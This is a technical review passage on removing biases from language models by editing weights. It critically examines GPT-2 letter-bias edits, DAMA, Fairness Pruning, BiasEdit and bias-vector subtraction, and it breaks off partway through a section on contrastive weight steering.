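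| Row | λ₂ | Lisa and Rachel (2 options) | Logic puzzles (3) | Years (4) | ARC-Challenge (4) | CommonsenseQA (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1853 | 6 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| 1853 | 5 | 76.8 | 100.0 | 69.2 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1853 | 4 | 30.7 | 58.8 | 26.3 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| 1853 | 3 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| 1853 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
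| 2859 | 8 | 44.6 | 100.0 | 58.8 | 93.7 | 60.1 |
| 2859 | 6 | 7.6 | 92.1 | 20.1 | 79.8 | 25.6 |
| 2859 | 4 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 2.3 |
| 2859 | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

As λ₂ falls from 8 to 2, accuracy after editing row 1853 drops from perfect to almost zero. λ₁ stays at 1, so the edit subtracts the same amount of "A" in every line of the table. If the bias in this row had been suppressing correct answers that GPT-2 would otherwise give, removing some of it should have recovered a fair number of them even at λ₂ = 2. Accuracy instead depends on how much of the right letter the edit adds. Li and Gao didn't vary λ₁, so a stronger subtraction might still help.

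Row 788 passed the search only half the time, and its top ten tokens include the lower-case "a" but not the capital. Yet editing it works better than editing row 1853. It scores 100% on all five sets down to λ₂ = 5, at least 97.8% at λ₂ = 4, and between 67.6% and 98.3% at λ₂ = 3. According to the derivation, the effect of the edit is proportional to the activation and doesn't depend on what the row contained before, so row 788 may work better simply because it activates more strongly at the colon. If so, these accuracies measure how strongly a row can affect the output, and are weak evidence about whether it was a source of the bias. Making the same edit to a strongly activating row that doesn't favour "A" would be a natural control, but Li and Gao don't report one.

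On the remaining 10% of questions, rewriting row 1853 also gives a score of 100% in every set at λ₂ = 8. Rewriting row 2859 gives scores mostly close to those in the table, except on the years questions, where the score is 92.3%, compared with 58.8% on the other 90%. A random tenth of the questions would hardly ever differ that much, so the two parts probably contain different kinds of question.

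Some of the percentages also don't match the listed question counts. Li and Gao list 32 questions about years in the smaller part, but no whole number out of 32 gives 92.3%, whereas 36 out of 39 does. The other percentages for GPT-2 Small fit totals of 52, 13, 52 and 39, where the paper lists 45, 12, 49 and 34. Each total is the listed number rounded up to the next multiple of 13. The same rule turns the three logic puzzles for GPT-2 XL into 13, which would explain the impossible percentages there. Perhaps the program ran questions in batches of 13 and filled the last batch with repeats. If so, some questions may count more than once, which could affect any score below 100%.

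### Where the right letter comes from

The edited GPT-2 Small answered all 446 questions correctly in the larger part of ARC-Challenge. A score of 100% is suspicious, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about 65 times as many parameters, got only 73.0% in the tests by Zheng, Yuan and colleagues.

GPT-2 Small also showed no such knowledge when Li and Gao gave it worked examples instead of editing it. Its average accuracy was 46.7% with one example and 46.5% with two. On the five sets described above, a model that picked blindly among the letters other than "A" would average about 48%, largely because of the two-option set. If Li and Gao used the same sets for this test, the examples may only have weakened the model's bias towards "A".

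The formula for the edit needs a letter to add, and there are three ways in which they could have chosen it.

The edits do not appear to have simply stored one fixed letter. A model that always answered B would do well only on the Lisa and Rachel questions. It would get about half of the logic puzzles right and a third or a quarter of the questions in the other sets, and the reported scores are far higher.

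They could have added together the unembedding vectors for every letter except "A". That sum wouldn't reveal the answer, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from the rest of the model. But a footnote in the published version describes taking the unembedding vector for "B or C or D or E", and its example extracts only the column for "B".

The remaining possibility is that Li and Gao looked up the correct letter for each question and recomputed the edit before the model answered, so the model repeated an answer that the edit had supplied. This fits both the perfect scores and their steady fall with λ₂. It also fits the notation, because they write "B/C/D/E" for the correct letter both when they measure the lead of "A" and when they swap attention weights between "A" and the correct option.

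The published paper seems to contradict this. It says that the improvement carried over to the smaller part, which was evaluated "without accessing the gold labels" (the right answers). Li and Gao's earlier preprint reports the same accuracies without that phrase. Neither version explains how else they found the letter for each question. The phrase may only mean that they chose the row without using the right answers. An appendix adds that every model's parameters are "frozen", which would fit a temporary change for each question but could simply mean that they did no training.

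So the paper doesn't settle whether the edit was recomputed for each question, although the scores are very hard to explain if it wasn't. The official code is in the GitHub repository ruizheliUOA/Anchored_Bias_GPT2. Anyone relying on the result should check there whether the update runs inside the loop over questions and whether it uses the index of the correct letter.

Two experiments would settle whether the edit itself supplies the answer, without reading the code. The first would put a wrong letter into the formula. If the model then gives that letter nearly every time, the edit determines the answer and the question hardly matters. The second would apply the edit to questions that have no right answer, with an arbitrary option of each labelled as correct. Li and Gao already have 80 multiple-choice questions made from random words and 80 made from random strings of characters, to which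 GPT-2 Small answered "A" 65% and 70% of the time, respectively. A score near 100% on these questions would show that the accuracy comes from the label put into the formula.

If the letter changed with each question, there is no single edited model to save and share, and the method is closer to a run-time intervention than to a weight edit. Li and Gao also tested edited models on ordinary text, which has no correct letter, so they must have chosen some version for that test, but they don't say which letter it contained.

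### What an edit without the answer key would look like

The experiment shows that one row can control GPT-2 Small's answer. Changing row 1853 alone moved the output to another letter on every question in the larger part, so the neuron must fire positively at the colon on all of them, and strongly enough to change the answer.

It is weaker evidence about what causes the bias. A direct test would be to set row 1853 to zero without adding anything, then count how often the model still outputs "A". The layer-by-layer figures suggest that it often would, because the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 also favour "A" in most cases.

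The simplest edit that needs no answer key is to leave out the added letter:

v′ = v − λu_A

The same value of λ then has to be used for every question. With the round numbers used earlier, λ = 1 gives every other letter a gain of 0.8 on "A", which wouldn't have been enough in the bookshelf question. Matching the gain of 7.2 takes λ = 9. But because the letters' vectors are similar, this lowers "A" by 18 and each of the other letters by 10.8. The model would then probably begin a sentence with "The" instead of answering with a letter.

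Equalising the letters avoids this problem. The aim is a new row that adds the same amount to "A", "B", "C" and "D", whatever that amount is. Let D be the matrix whose three columns are u_A − u_B, u_A − u_C and u_A − u_D. The smallest change to v that makes the row neutral between the four letters is

v′ = v − D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀv

This removes the part of v that distinguishes one letter from another and keeps the rest, including most of its effect on words like "The". The row's direct effect is then neutral whatever the neuron's activation, even if it is negative. In the example with round numbers, the average logit of the four letters also stays the same. In a real GPT-2 model, one should first multiply each unembedding vector by the learned weights of the final layer normalisation, since those weights affect how much each entry of the stream contributes to the logits.

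Li and Gao report neither of these edits. Their lowest setting of λ₂ is 2, so even their weakest edit boosts the correct letter. An edit made without the answer key would probably look much less impressive. In the bookshelf question, "B" was in about twentieth place, and removing "A" would leave "The" in front. It would make sense to compare only the logits of the option letters, before and after the edit. Accuracy might still stay close to chance if GPT-2 Small can't answer the questions. The edit could still count as removing the bias if the model chose the four letters about equally often on balanced questions and its accuracy didn't fall.

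## Removing a direction or a set of neurons from MLP layers

Making one row neutral between the option letters removes part of a single value vector. DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), a 2023 method by Limisiewicz and colleagues, applies the same kind of operation to every value vector in nine layers to remove gender stereotypes. Fairness Pruning, from July 2026, switches off a few neurons completely. Neither method needs an answer key. In one test, DAMA nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes on pronouns. Fairness Pruning increased bias about as readily as it reduced it.

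### Finding the layers with causal tracing

DAMA chooses its layers with causal tracing, the search method that ROME uses for facts. Limisiewicz and colleagues adapted it to measure a preference between two pronouns. For a prompt such as "The lifeguard laughed because", it works as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the program stores the output of every MLP at every token.
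2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of the profession word. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the profession embeddings. Less noise left some of the stereotype in place, and more could have hidden the fact that the subject is a person.
3. The program repeats the corrupted run but replaces the output of one MLP at one token with the stored clean output. It then records the probability of "he" minus the probability of "she", and does the same for every other layer and token.

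If restoring one MLP's output brings back the preference for "he", that output carries enough information about the profession to affect the pronoun. Limisiewicz and colleagues fit their regression separately at each layer and token position to find out what kind of information it is. A high a_s indicates the stereotype, and a high a_f indicates legitimate gender information.

In the 32-layer LLaMA 7B, the regression fitted best at the profession word in layers 0–5 and at the last token in layers 18–25. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited around the later range because it carried less of the legitimate gender signal and because they expected an edit there to work better on professions not used to build it. In the last few layers a_s was slightly negative, so the MLPs there seem to counteract the stereotype.

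Tracing attention outputs gave a more diffuse pattern. Limisiewicz and colleagues conclude that attention mostly passes on bias from the MLPs, but the pattern could also mean that many attention layers each contribute a little.

### Building the projection

The edit starts from prompts about professions whose definitions don't include a gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues leave out words like "actress", hoping to preserve what the model knows about them. They then carry out four steps at each layer.

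The method runs each prompt up to the layer and records the neuron activations at the last token as the key k. Multiplying k by the MLP's output matrix W gives h = Wk, the vector the layer currently adds to the residual stream.

**Values.** For each prompt they look for three replacement outputs, which make the model continue with "he", "she" and "they". Each comes from 20 steps of gradient descent on

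−log P(pronoun) + 0.0625 × KL + 0.2‖v‖²

The KL term measures how much the replacement changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts, and the last term keeps v short.

Partial least squares is a statistical method that finds directions in one set of vectors that vary together with directions in another. Here the two sets are the current outputs h and the pronoun values v. The first 256 directions become the columns of a matrix B.

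The published description of this step has a problem. Limisiewicz and colleagues subtract from the three values of each prompt their mean, then pair all three with the same h. The centred values add up to zero, so their covariances with h cancel out:

h v_heᵀ + h v_sheᵀ + h v_theyᵀ = h(v_he + v_she + v_they)ᵀ = 0

Taken literally, this leaves partial least squares with no directions to find. The code may centre or pair the vectors differently, so anyone reimplementing DAMA should check it. Removing 256 random directions would be a useful control, but the paper doesn't report this test.

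**Projection.** The last step removes these directions from the layer's output:

P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ, W′ = PW

I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Here the value vectors are the columns of W, so the multiplication applies P to each of them.

In two dimensions, suppose that B has a single column, b = (2, 1), which points from "she" towards "he". Then bᵀb = 5, and P has the rows (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). P turns the value vector (3, 4) into (−1, 2). It removes (4, 2), which is twice b, and the dot product of what remains with b is −2 + 2 = 0. P would turn a value vector of (4, 2) into (0, 0) and leave (−1, 2) unchanged.

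After the edit, the layer's output has no component along b, whichever neurons fire and however strongly, because the output is a weighted sum of value vectors. By contrast, the effect of Li and Gao's edit to GPT-2 reverses when the neuron's activation is negative. But the projection treats "actress" the same as "nurse", which helps explain why DAMA also removed most of the legitimate gender signal.

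In LLaMA 7B, Limisiewicz and colleagues edit layers 21–29 in order. Each edited MLP can still write to 3,840 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. They chose the range of layers partly through a limited search over settings, and it overlaps with the traced layers only from 21 to 25.

### The theorem behind it

Limisiewicz and colleagues support the projection with a theorem. Let K contain the keys, V the outputs one would like for them, and C the directions to remove. Among all matrices W whose outputs for these keys are at right angles to C, the one with the smallest squared error ‖WK − V‖² is

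Ŵ = P V Kᵀ(KKᵀ)⁻¹

Everything after P is the ordinary least-squares solution without the restriction. If the trained matrix W already equals that solution, then Ŵ = PW, which is DAMA's edit. Limisiewicz and colleagues assume that it does because the model was trained with gradient descent. This assumption is doubtful, since training reduced the error in the whole model's next-token predictions and did not fit this layer to target outputs of its own.

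A weaker result holds without the assumption. If V is the layer's current output, so that V = WK, the least-squares solution is W itself, provided there are enough different keys for the inverse to exist. By the theorem, PW then removes C while changing the layer's outputs on those keys as little as possible.

Neither version shows that C contains only stereotypes. The projection also removes any other information that the layer writes in those 256 dimensions, although Limisiewicz and colleagues claim that it works "without affecting other correlations" in the layer. The theorem doesn't cover attention or the unedited MLPs, which can still make one pronoun more likely.

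### Bias in LLaMA 7B after the edit

Limisiewicz and colleagues compared DAMA with MEMIT and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains two small matrices and adds their product to a weight matrix. They applied MEMIT and LoRA to the MLP output matrices of nine layers chosen by causal tracing, and trained them to predict a randomly drawn pronoun after each stereotyped prompt.

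| Measure | Original | DAMA | MEMIT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of stereotype, a_s | 0.235 | −0.005 | 0.209 | 0.144 |
| General lean towards "he", b | 0.072 | −0.006 | 0.071 | −0.040 |
| WinoBias accuracy (%) | 59.1 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| WinoBias stereotype gap (points) | 40.3 | 31.5 | 40.5 | 34.4 |
| WinoBias male–female gap (points) | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| SS (gender) | 71.9 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 62.9 |
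| LMS (gender) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 89.0 |

DAMA did best on the test that most resembles the prompts it was built from. After "The lifeguard laughed because", the original model gave "he" a probability of 26% and "she" 11%, while the edited model gave them 9% and 10%. After "The nurse laughed because", the edit lowered the probability of "she" from 39% to 5% and raised that of "he" from 4% to 5%. LoRA did better than DAMA on the stereotype score (SS) but worse on the language modelling score (LMS).

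MEMIT barely changed anything. Limisiewicz and colleagues think this is because it alters only the associations selected for editing, and so doesn't generalise to new professions. The formula for a single edit of this kind supports their explanation. Adding Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ to W, where C now summarises ordinary keys as it does in ROME, changes the output for some other key k by

Λ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k)

The factor in brackets is small unless k resembles the edited key k\*. This keeps a fact edit specific, but it also makes an edit built from some professions less likely to work on others. DAMA's projection, by contrast, applies to every key. MEMIT's scores on the professions used to build the edit would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report them.

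### Zeroing individual neurons

Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, start from neurons instead of directions. They tested Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, two small Meta models, and Salamandra-2B, whose training included a lot of Spanish. In these models a neuron's activation is the product of two responses to the stream vector x:

cₙ = SiLU(gₙ · x) × (wₙ · x)

SiLU is a smooth function that brings strongly negative values close to zero. The layer then adds cₙ times the neuron's value vector to the stream, as in GPT-2.

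The search uses pairs of prompts that differ in one demographic word, such as "A [man/woman] approached the officer on the street. The officer assumed". There are 70 pairs in English and 100 in Spanish, covering age, gender, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, and religion. Both prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens. For each neuron, Martra and colleagues average the activation over all tokens of each prompt and compute

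BiasScore = average over pairs of |mean activation on prompt 1 − mean activation on prompt 2|

They then select the highest-scoring neurons and set their weights, including the value vectors, to zero. In 20 experiments, they zero 1 to 40 neurons at a time. Forty neurons are about 0.03% of the 131,072 in Llama-3.2-1B.

The score measures how sensitive a neuron is to a demographic word, which is not the same as bias. A model has to represent "Muslim" and "Christian" differently to understand a sentence about either. The score also leaves out the value vector, so a neuron can rank highly even if its output has no effect on the answer.

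#### Where the neurons are

The final layer had the highest average score in all 30 combinations of model, language and category. Of the 200 highest-scoring neurons in each category, the final layer contained 79–94% in Salamandra-2B, 54–80% in Llama-3.2-1B and 37.5–69% in Llama-3.2-3B. They were scattered across that layer, so one could not remove them as a contiguous block. Some of this concentration may be an artefact, because the score uses raw activations and so tends to be higher in layers where activations are generally large. Dividing each neuron's score by its usual variation would correct for this.

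Martra and colleagues also conclude that the categories have largely separate neurons. In the two Llama models, they took the top 1% of neurons for each category and measured the overlap between categories with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. The values were between 0.204 and 0.324, from which the paper mistakenly infers that 66–88% of each category's neurons appear in no other category. When two sets are the same size, an index of J means that each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its members with the other. Any two categories therefore share 34–49% of their neurons, leaving 51–66% unshared, and comparing a category with all four others can only reduce the share that is unique to it.

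#### When zeroing increased the bias

Martra and colleagues measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups, and with a Spanish version, EsBBQ. Each question is either disambiguated, meaning that the text contains the answer, or ambiguous, in which case the model should choose the "unknown" option. A positive bias score means that the model leans towards the stereotype, and a negative score that it leans the other way. The table gives the scores for English questions about religion after zeroing the neurons selected for religion.

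| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous (%) | Disambiguated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| | 1 | 5.00 | 4.76 |
| | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

In the 1B model, zeroing five neurons reduced one score and raised the other, and zeroing 40 raised both. In the 3B model, zeroing five neurons raised both scores slightly, while zeroing 20 brought both closer to zero and reversed the sign of one. When the scores were averaged over all BBQ categories, none of the eight experiments on the 1B model lowered both, and two raised both.

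The generated text was just as mixed. After Martra and colleagues zeroed the top five neurons for race in the 1B model, it wrote that a police officer announced a search, where the original model had the officer threaten to shoot a Black man. But the edited model also wrote that neighbours hated a Latino family for not being white, which the original had not done.

Martra and colleagues attribute these results to the absolute value in BiasScore. A neuron that fires at 3 for "Muslim" and 1 for "Christian" gets the same score as one that fires at 1 and 3. One may strengthen the stereotype and the other weaken it, so the effect of zeroing both depends on which is stronger. They propose using pairs in which one prompt is known to produce the biased response, so the score can have a sign.

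The sign of the activation difference is still not enough, because a neuron's effect also depends on its value vector. For a neuron in the final layer, a better score would be roughly

(c₁ − c₂) × (u_stereotyped − u_other) · v

where c₁ and c₂ are its activations on the two prompts where the model answers, and u stands for the unembedding vectors of the two possible answers. This is positive if the neuron moves the model towards the stereotyped answer more on the first prompt than on the second. Martra and colleagues point to research on BERT by Voria and colleagues (2026), who selected neurons by their contribution to the stereotyped answer. Zeroing one to three neurons per stereotype consistently made that answer less likely.

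DAMA's tracing results suggest that the final layers of LLaMA 7B counteract stereotypes. If the same is true of Llama-3.2, a search that selects mostly final-layer neurons will often remove neurons that reduce stereotyping.

Some of the changes are also very small. The ambiguous scores in the table all fit whole numbers out of 600, so the drop from 5.33% to 3.67% would be a net change of ten answers. The Spanish religion scores fit whole numbers out of 216, so the 1B model's net changes would be five answers for the ambiguous score (−3.24% to −5.56%) and one for the disambiguated score (−7.41% to −6.94%). Martra and colleagues describe these changes as movement in opposite directions. The paper gives no confidence intervals and no results for zeroing random neurons in the final layer, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is specific to the selected neurons.

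Scores changed more in Salamandra-2B, but the changes don't support the idea that each category has its own neurons. Zeroing five neurons selected for religion moved the model's disambiguated religion score in Spanish from −6.94% to −11.57%, while zeroing 40 moved it to −0.46%. Zeroing five neurons selected for age moved the ambiguous religion score from −9.72% to −14.81%.

#### What the models retained

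Martra and colleagues tested four of the edited 1B models on five measures of general ability. Scores ranged from 97.93% to 101.34% of the original model's, with a mean of 99.49%. The abstract links this figure to zeroing "at most 40 neurons", but the four models had only 5 or 20 neurons zeroed, and the paper doesn't report general ability for any 40-neuron edit. The 3B model's worst result was 97.57%, for predicting Wikipedia text with 20 neurons zeroed. Martra and colleagues did not run these tests on the edited versions of Salamandra-2B.

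Expressing a loss as a percentage of the original score also makes it look smaller when the original model is close to chance. The 1B model scored 37.2% on ARC-Challenge, where guessing gives about 25%. Its largest drop, 0.77 points, is 2% of that score but about 6% of the margin above chance.

Martra and colleagues conclude that demographic processing and general ability depend on separable circuits. Their evidence is weak, because removing 20 random neurons from a model with 131,072 MLP neurons might well do just as little damage.

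### Does finding a behaviour show where to edit it?

DAMA and Fairness Pruning are both based on the assumption that one should first find the components responsible for a bias and then change them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect at several layers and how well ROME could replace the fact by editing each of those layers.

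Edits did not generally work better where the tracing effect was larger, as they should if tracing identifies the best place to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

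ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain on this measure. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other measures of success, a second set of facts and GPT-2 XL. They also tried other editing goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a bias. Across all goals and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variance.

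Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, which would allow an edit in one layer to override information from others. According to *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a rank-one edit can do this by activating a dormant pathway, a route through an MLP that the model doesn't normally use but that can still affect its output. Such an edit works whether or not the layer stored the fact.

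A successful edit is poor evidence that the behaviour was located in the edited components. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 7B. A simple intervention worked much better on 16 attention heads chosen by a localisation method than on random heads. When they optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often worked as well as the chosen set.

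Later results on choosing layers by causal tracing are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* finds that the traced layers overlap with the best layers to edit but don't match them exactly, and it selects layers by measuring edit success directly. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), choosing Gemma3's layers by tracing instead of always editing the last three raised one measure of generalisation from 70.9 to 75.0. Three other measures improved by less than half a point, and one got worse.

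The strongest argument for localising an edit is that the change may last longer. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that causal tracing tends to select components that extract a fact at a late stage, and that edits are more robust when they target the MLPs that look the fact up. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) chose in advance which weights would store invented personal data, so that the correct locations were known, and then tried to make the models forget the data. The most precise of three existing methods suppressed the data well but scored only 0.515 for changing the right weights, where 0.5 is chance. A method given the true locations scored 0.915, and its models leaked the fewest email addresses after further training. For numerical data such as phone numbers, the best existing method was equally resistant to leaks.

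These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit changes the output but not whether the old information can return. This distinction could also matter when correcting a bias, since developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. Limisiewicz and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning restores the stereotypes that DAMA removes.

Their experiment on layer choice doesn't show whether tracing was necessary either, because they always started at layer 22 (probably the layer listed as 21 elsewhere, under a different numbering) and added later layers one at a time. Editing more layers reduced bias further but made the model worse at predicting text. Including the last two layers made both bias and text prediction worse, which fits the tracing result that the MLPs there counteract the stereotype. This is some evidence that tracing can identify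 layers to avoid editing.

But they never edited a block of layers outside the chosen region, so the experiment can't show that this region was better than others. A direct test would start the nine-layer block at several different layers, such as 0, 6, 12 and 18, and compare the remaining bias at the same loss in text prediction. For the earliest block, the keys should come from the profession word, because tracing found the signal there in layers 0–5. If blocks outside the traced ranges did equally well, a plain search over layers would be enough to choose where to edit.

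## Computing the weight change by training

DAMA and Fairness Pruning search for where to edit, then change the weights there by a fixed rule. Training can instead set the size and direction of the change, using gradient descent on examples of biased text. BiasEdit does this with a small network that computes the edit. Other methods fine-tune whole models and add or subtract the differences between their weights. Some of these methods get much closer to the ideal scores than DAMA did, but BiasEdit computes its edits from the same sentences used to test them, and some of the others are hard to distinguish from fine-tuning.

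### BiasEdit: a network that writes the edit

Ordinary fine-tuning relies on the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. It takes a small step, recomputes the gradient and repeats this many times. BiasEdit makes the whole change in one step. For each matrix W that it may alter, a small auxiliary network (the editor) takes the gradient of a debiasing loss and outputs the change:

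W̃ = W + editor(gradient of L_d with respect to W)

The language model's weights stay frozen while the editor is trained. Xu and colleagues took the editor's design from MEND and MALMEN, two methods for editing facts. In GPT-2 Medium, they edited the MLP output matrices in the last three of the 24 layers, which hold about 12.6 million weights, or 3.5% of the model.

The editor learns by minimising L_d + λL_r, where

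L_d = KL(P̃(stereotyped) ‖ P̃(anti-stereotyped)) + KL(P̃(anti-stereotyped) ‖ P̃(stereotyped))

L_r = KL(P(meaningless) ‖ P̃(meaningless))

P stands for the original model and P̃ for the edited one. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical.

The debiasing loss L_d has two terms because KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 in one order and 0.51 in the other. With only one term, the penalty for the same imbalance would depend on which sentence was labelled "stereotyped". The sum of the two terms is 0.88 either way. A single term would still reach zero only when the distributions matched, so adding the second changes how the editor learns but not its goal. Both terms use the edited model, because neither sentence is a fixed target for the other.

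The paper defines P as a single number, the average log probability of a sentence's tokens, but KL divergence compares whole distributions. Anyone reimplementing BiasEdit should check the code (GitHub repository zjunlp/BiasEdit) to see what the loss compares.

L_d would also be zero if the edited model gave both sentences the same very low probability. The retention loss L_r is meant to prevent this by keeping the model's predictions for the meaningless sentence ("Girls tend to be more fish than boys") close to the original ones. L_r measures the difference in only one direction, which is enough because the original model is a fixed reference. GPT-2 Medium's language modelling score (LMS) on the gender items fell by 52 points without L_r and by 9 points with it. But L_r constrains only the predictions for the meaningless sentence, so the two meaningful sentences can still both become less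 likely.

#### Scores on GPT-2 Medium

Xu and colleagues trained the editor on 3,134 StereoSet items about gender, race and religion, and used another 392 to choose settings. The final test had 1,292 items, of which 253 were about gender, 962 about race and 77 about religion. An edit computed from a single item has a limited effect, so BiasEdit computes each edit from a batch. Xu and colleagues tried batches of 8, 16 and 64.

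The BiasEdit paper compares its method with four older ones. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) fine-tunes the model on text with words such as "he" and "she" exchanged. SentenceDebias finds the main directions in which sentence representations differ between groups and subtracts them. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the group and removes the directions it relies on. Self-Debias prompts the model to produce biased text, then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made more likely. Of the four, only CDA retrains the model's weights. The table gives the stereotype score (SS), where 50 is ideal.

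| Method | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Medium | 65.58 | 61.63 | 62.57 |
| CDA | 63.29 | 61.36 | 61.79 |
| SentenceDebias | 67.99 | 58.97 | 56.64 |
| Self-Debias | 60.28 | 57.29 | 57.61 |
| INLP | 63.17 | 60.00 | 58.57 |
| BiasEdit | 49.42 | 56.34 | 53.55 |

BiasEdit has the best score in every column, and its lead on gender is large. The religion scores are less informative. On 77 items, an unbiased model would score between about 39 and 61 in 95% of cases, and every method except CDA falls in that range.

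The comparison also favours BiasEdit because its editor computes edits from the test sentences. At test time, the editor receives both versions of the sentences and computes a separate edit from each batch, and Xu and colleagues average the scores over all these edits. The gender items produce four separately edited models with batches of 64 and 32 with batches of 8, so the score of 49.42 is an average over several models. None of the four older methods, as the paper describes them, computes its correction from the test pairs.

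The words in the blanks were new to the editor, so the result shows that it can write a balancing edit for new pairs. But a developer who wants to release one unbiased model needs to know whether an edit computed from some sentences also works on others. A direct test would compute the edit from one batch and score it on the remaining batches.

BiasEdit's results on other test sets are weaker. On the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, it took GPT-2 Medium from 61.46 to 53.08, but CDA (51.04), Self-Debias (50.00) and INLP (47.92) all ended closer to 50. When Xu and colleagues replaced the words in the StereoSet blanks with synonyms, the gender SS was 52.53 both before and after the edit, so this test had little gender bias to remove.

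When Xu and colleagues traced gender bias in GPT-2 Medium, MLPs had their strongest effect in layers 0–5, but editing the last three layers worked best. This supports the finding of Hase and colleagues that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit.

### Subtracting a bias learned on purpose

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original as a vector. Adding the vector to the original gives the model what the fine-tuning taught it, and subtracting the vector should do the reverse. Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi (2024), in *Bias Vector*, used subtraction to reduce stereotypes. They fine-tuned a model until it was more biased, then moved the original model's weights in the opposite direction:

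V = θ_biased − θ, θ′ = θ − λV

θ stands for all the model's weights and λ for the strength of the edit. The training data were StereoSet sentences with the stereotyped word filled in. Shirafuji and colleagues give a total of 8,498 sentences, although their figures for the four categories add up to 8,858. They trained on these for 30 epochs so that the model would overfit to the stereotypes, and they left the layer normalisation weights out of the subtraction. The method needs no balanced or anti-stereotyped text, which is its main practical attraction.

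The experiments measured bias in three encoders (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) with SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test. SEAT checks, for example, whether a model's vectors for sentences about science are closer to those for sentences about men than to those for sentences about women. The result is an effect size, where zero means no difference. The table also gives the average score on GLUE, a set of language tasks, after further fine-tuning on each task.

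| λ | BERT: SEAT | BERT: GLUE | ALBERT: SEAT | ALBERT: GLUE | RoBERTa: SEAT | RoBERTa: GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.672 | 0.776 | 0.675 | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.779 | 0.534 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.792 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.678 | 0.311 | 0.473 | 0.272 | 0.737 |
| 100 | 0.202 | 0.367 | 0.201 | 0.373 | 0.411 | 0.370 |

At λ = 1, the effect size fell by 0.177 on average, and GLUE scores hardly changed. At λ = 100, the effect sizes of BERT and ALBERT were even smaller, but only because the models had stopped working. At that setting, all three models scored 0.495 on a GLUE task with two possible answers, which is no better than chance.

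Shirafuji and colleagues varied λ from 0.01 to 10,000. On the gender and race tests they examined most closely, the bias first shrank, then reversed, and finally went to zero as the models lost the ability to tell any of the sentences apart. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting too large a multiple of the weight change can damage general abilities, and that the effect may differ between demographic groups. A network's behaviour doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so an edit that works at λ = 1 may fail badly at λ = 10.

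The vector also doesn't isolate one kind of bias. Vectors trained on a single category reduced bias much less than the combined one, and the gender vector raised ALBERT's average effect size from 0.675 to 0.736. This may simply be because each category has fewer sentences. But training for 30 epochs on StereoSet probably also fits the model to short, simple sentences about a few topics, so subtracting V would also remove some of its ability to handle such sentences.

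### Why two opposed fine-tunes work better than one

Contrastive weight steering tries to avoid this problem by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the opposite behaviour. For sycophancy, one copy (θ₊) learns to agree with the user and the other (θ₋) learns not to. The direction to remove is the difference between the two changes:

w = (θ₊ − θ) − (θ₋ − θ) = θ₊ − θ₋, θ′ = θ − λw

Suppose a model has just two parameters, one for answering briefly and one for agreeing with the user, with starting values of (2.0, 1.0). All the training answers are brief, so training makes both copies of the model answer more briefly.

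| Model | Briefness | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 |
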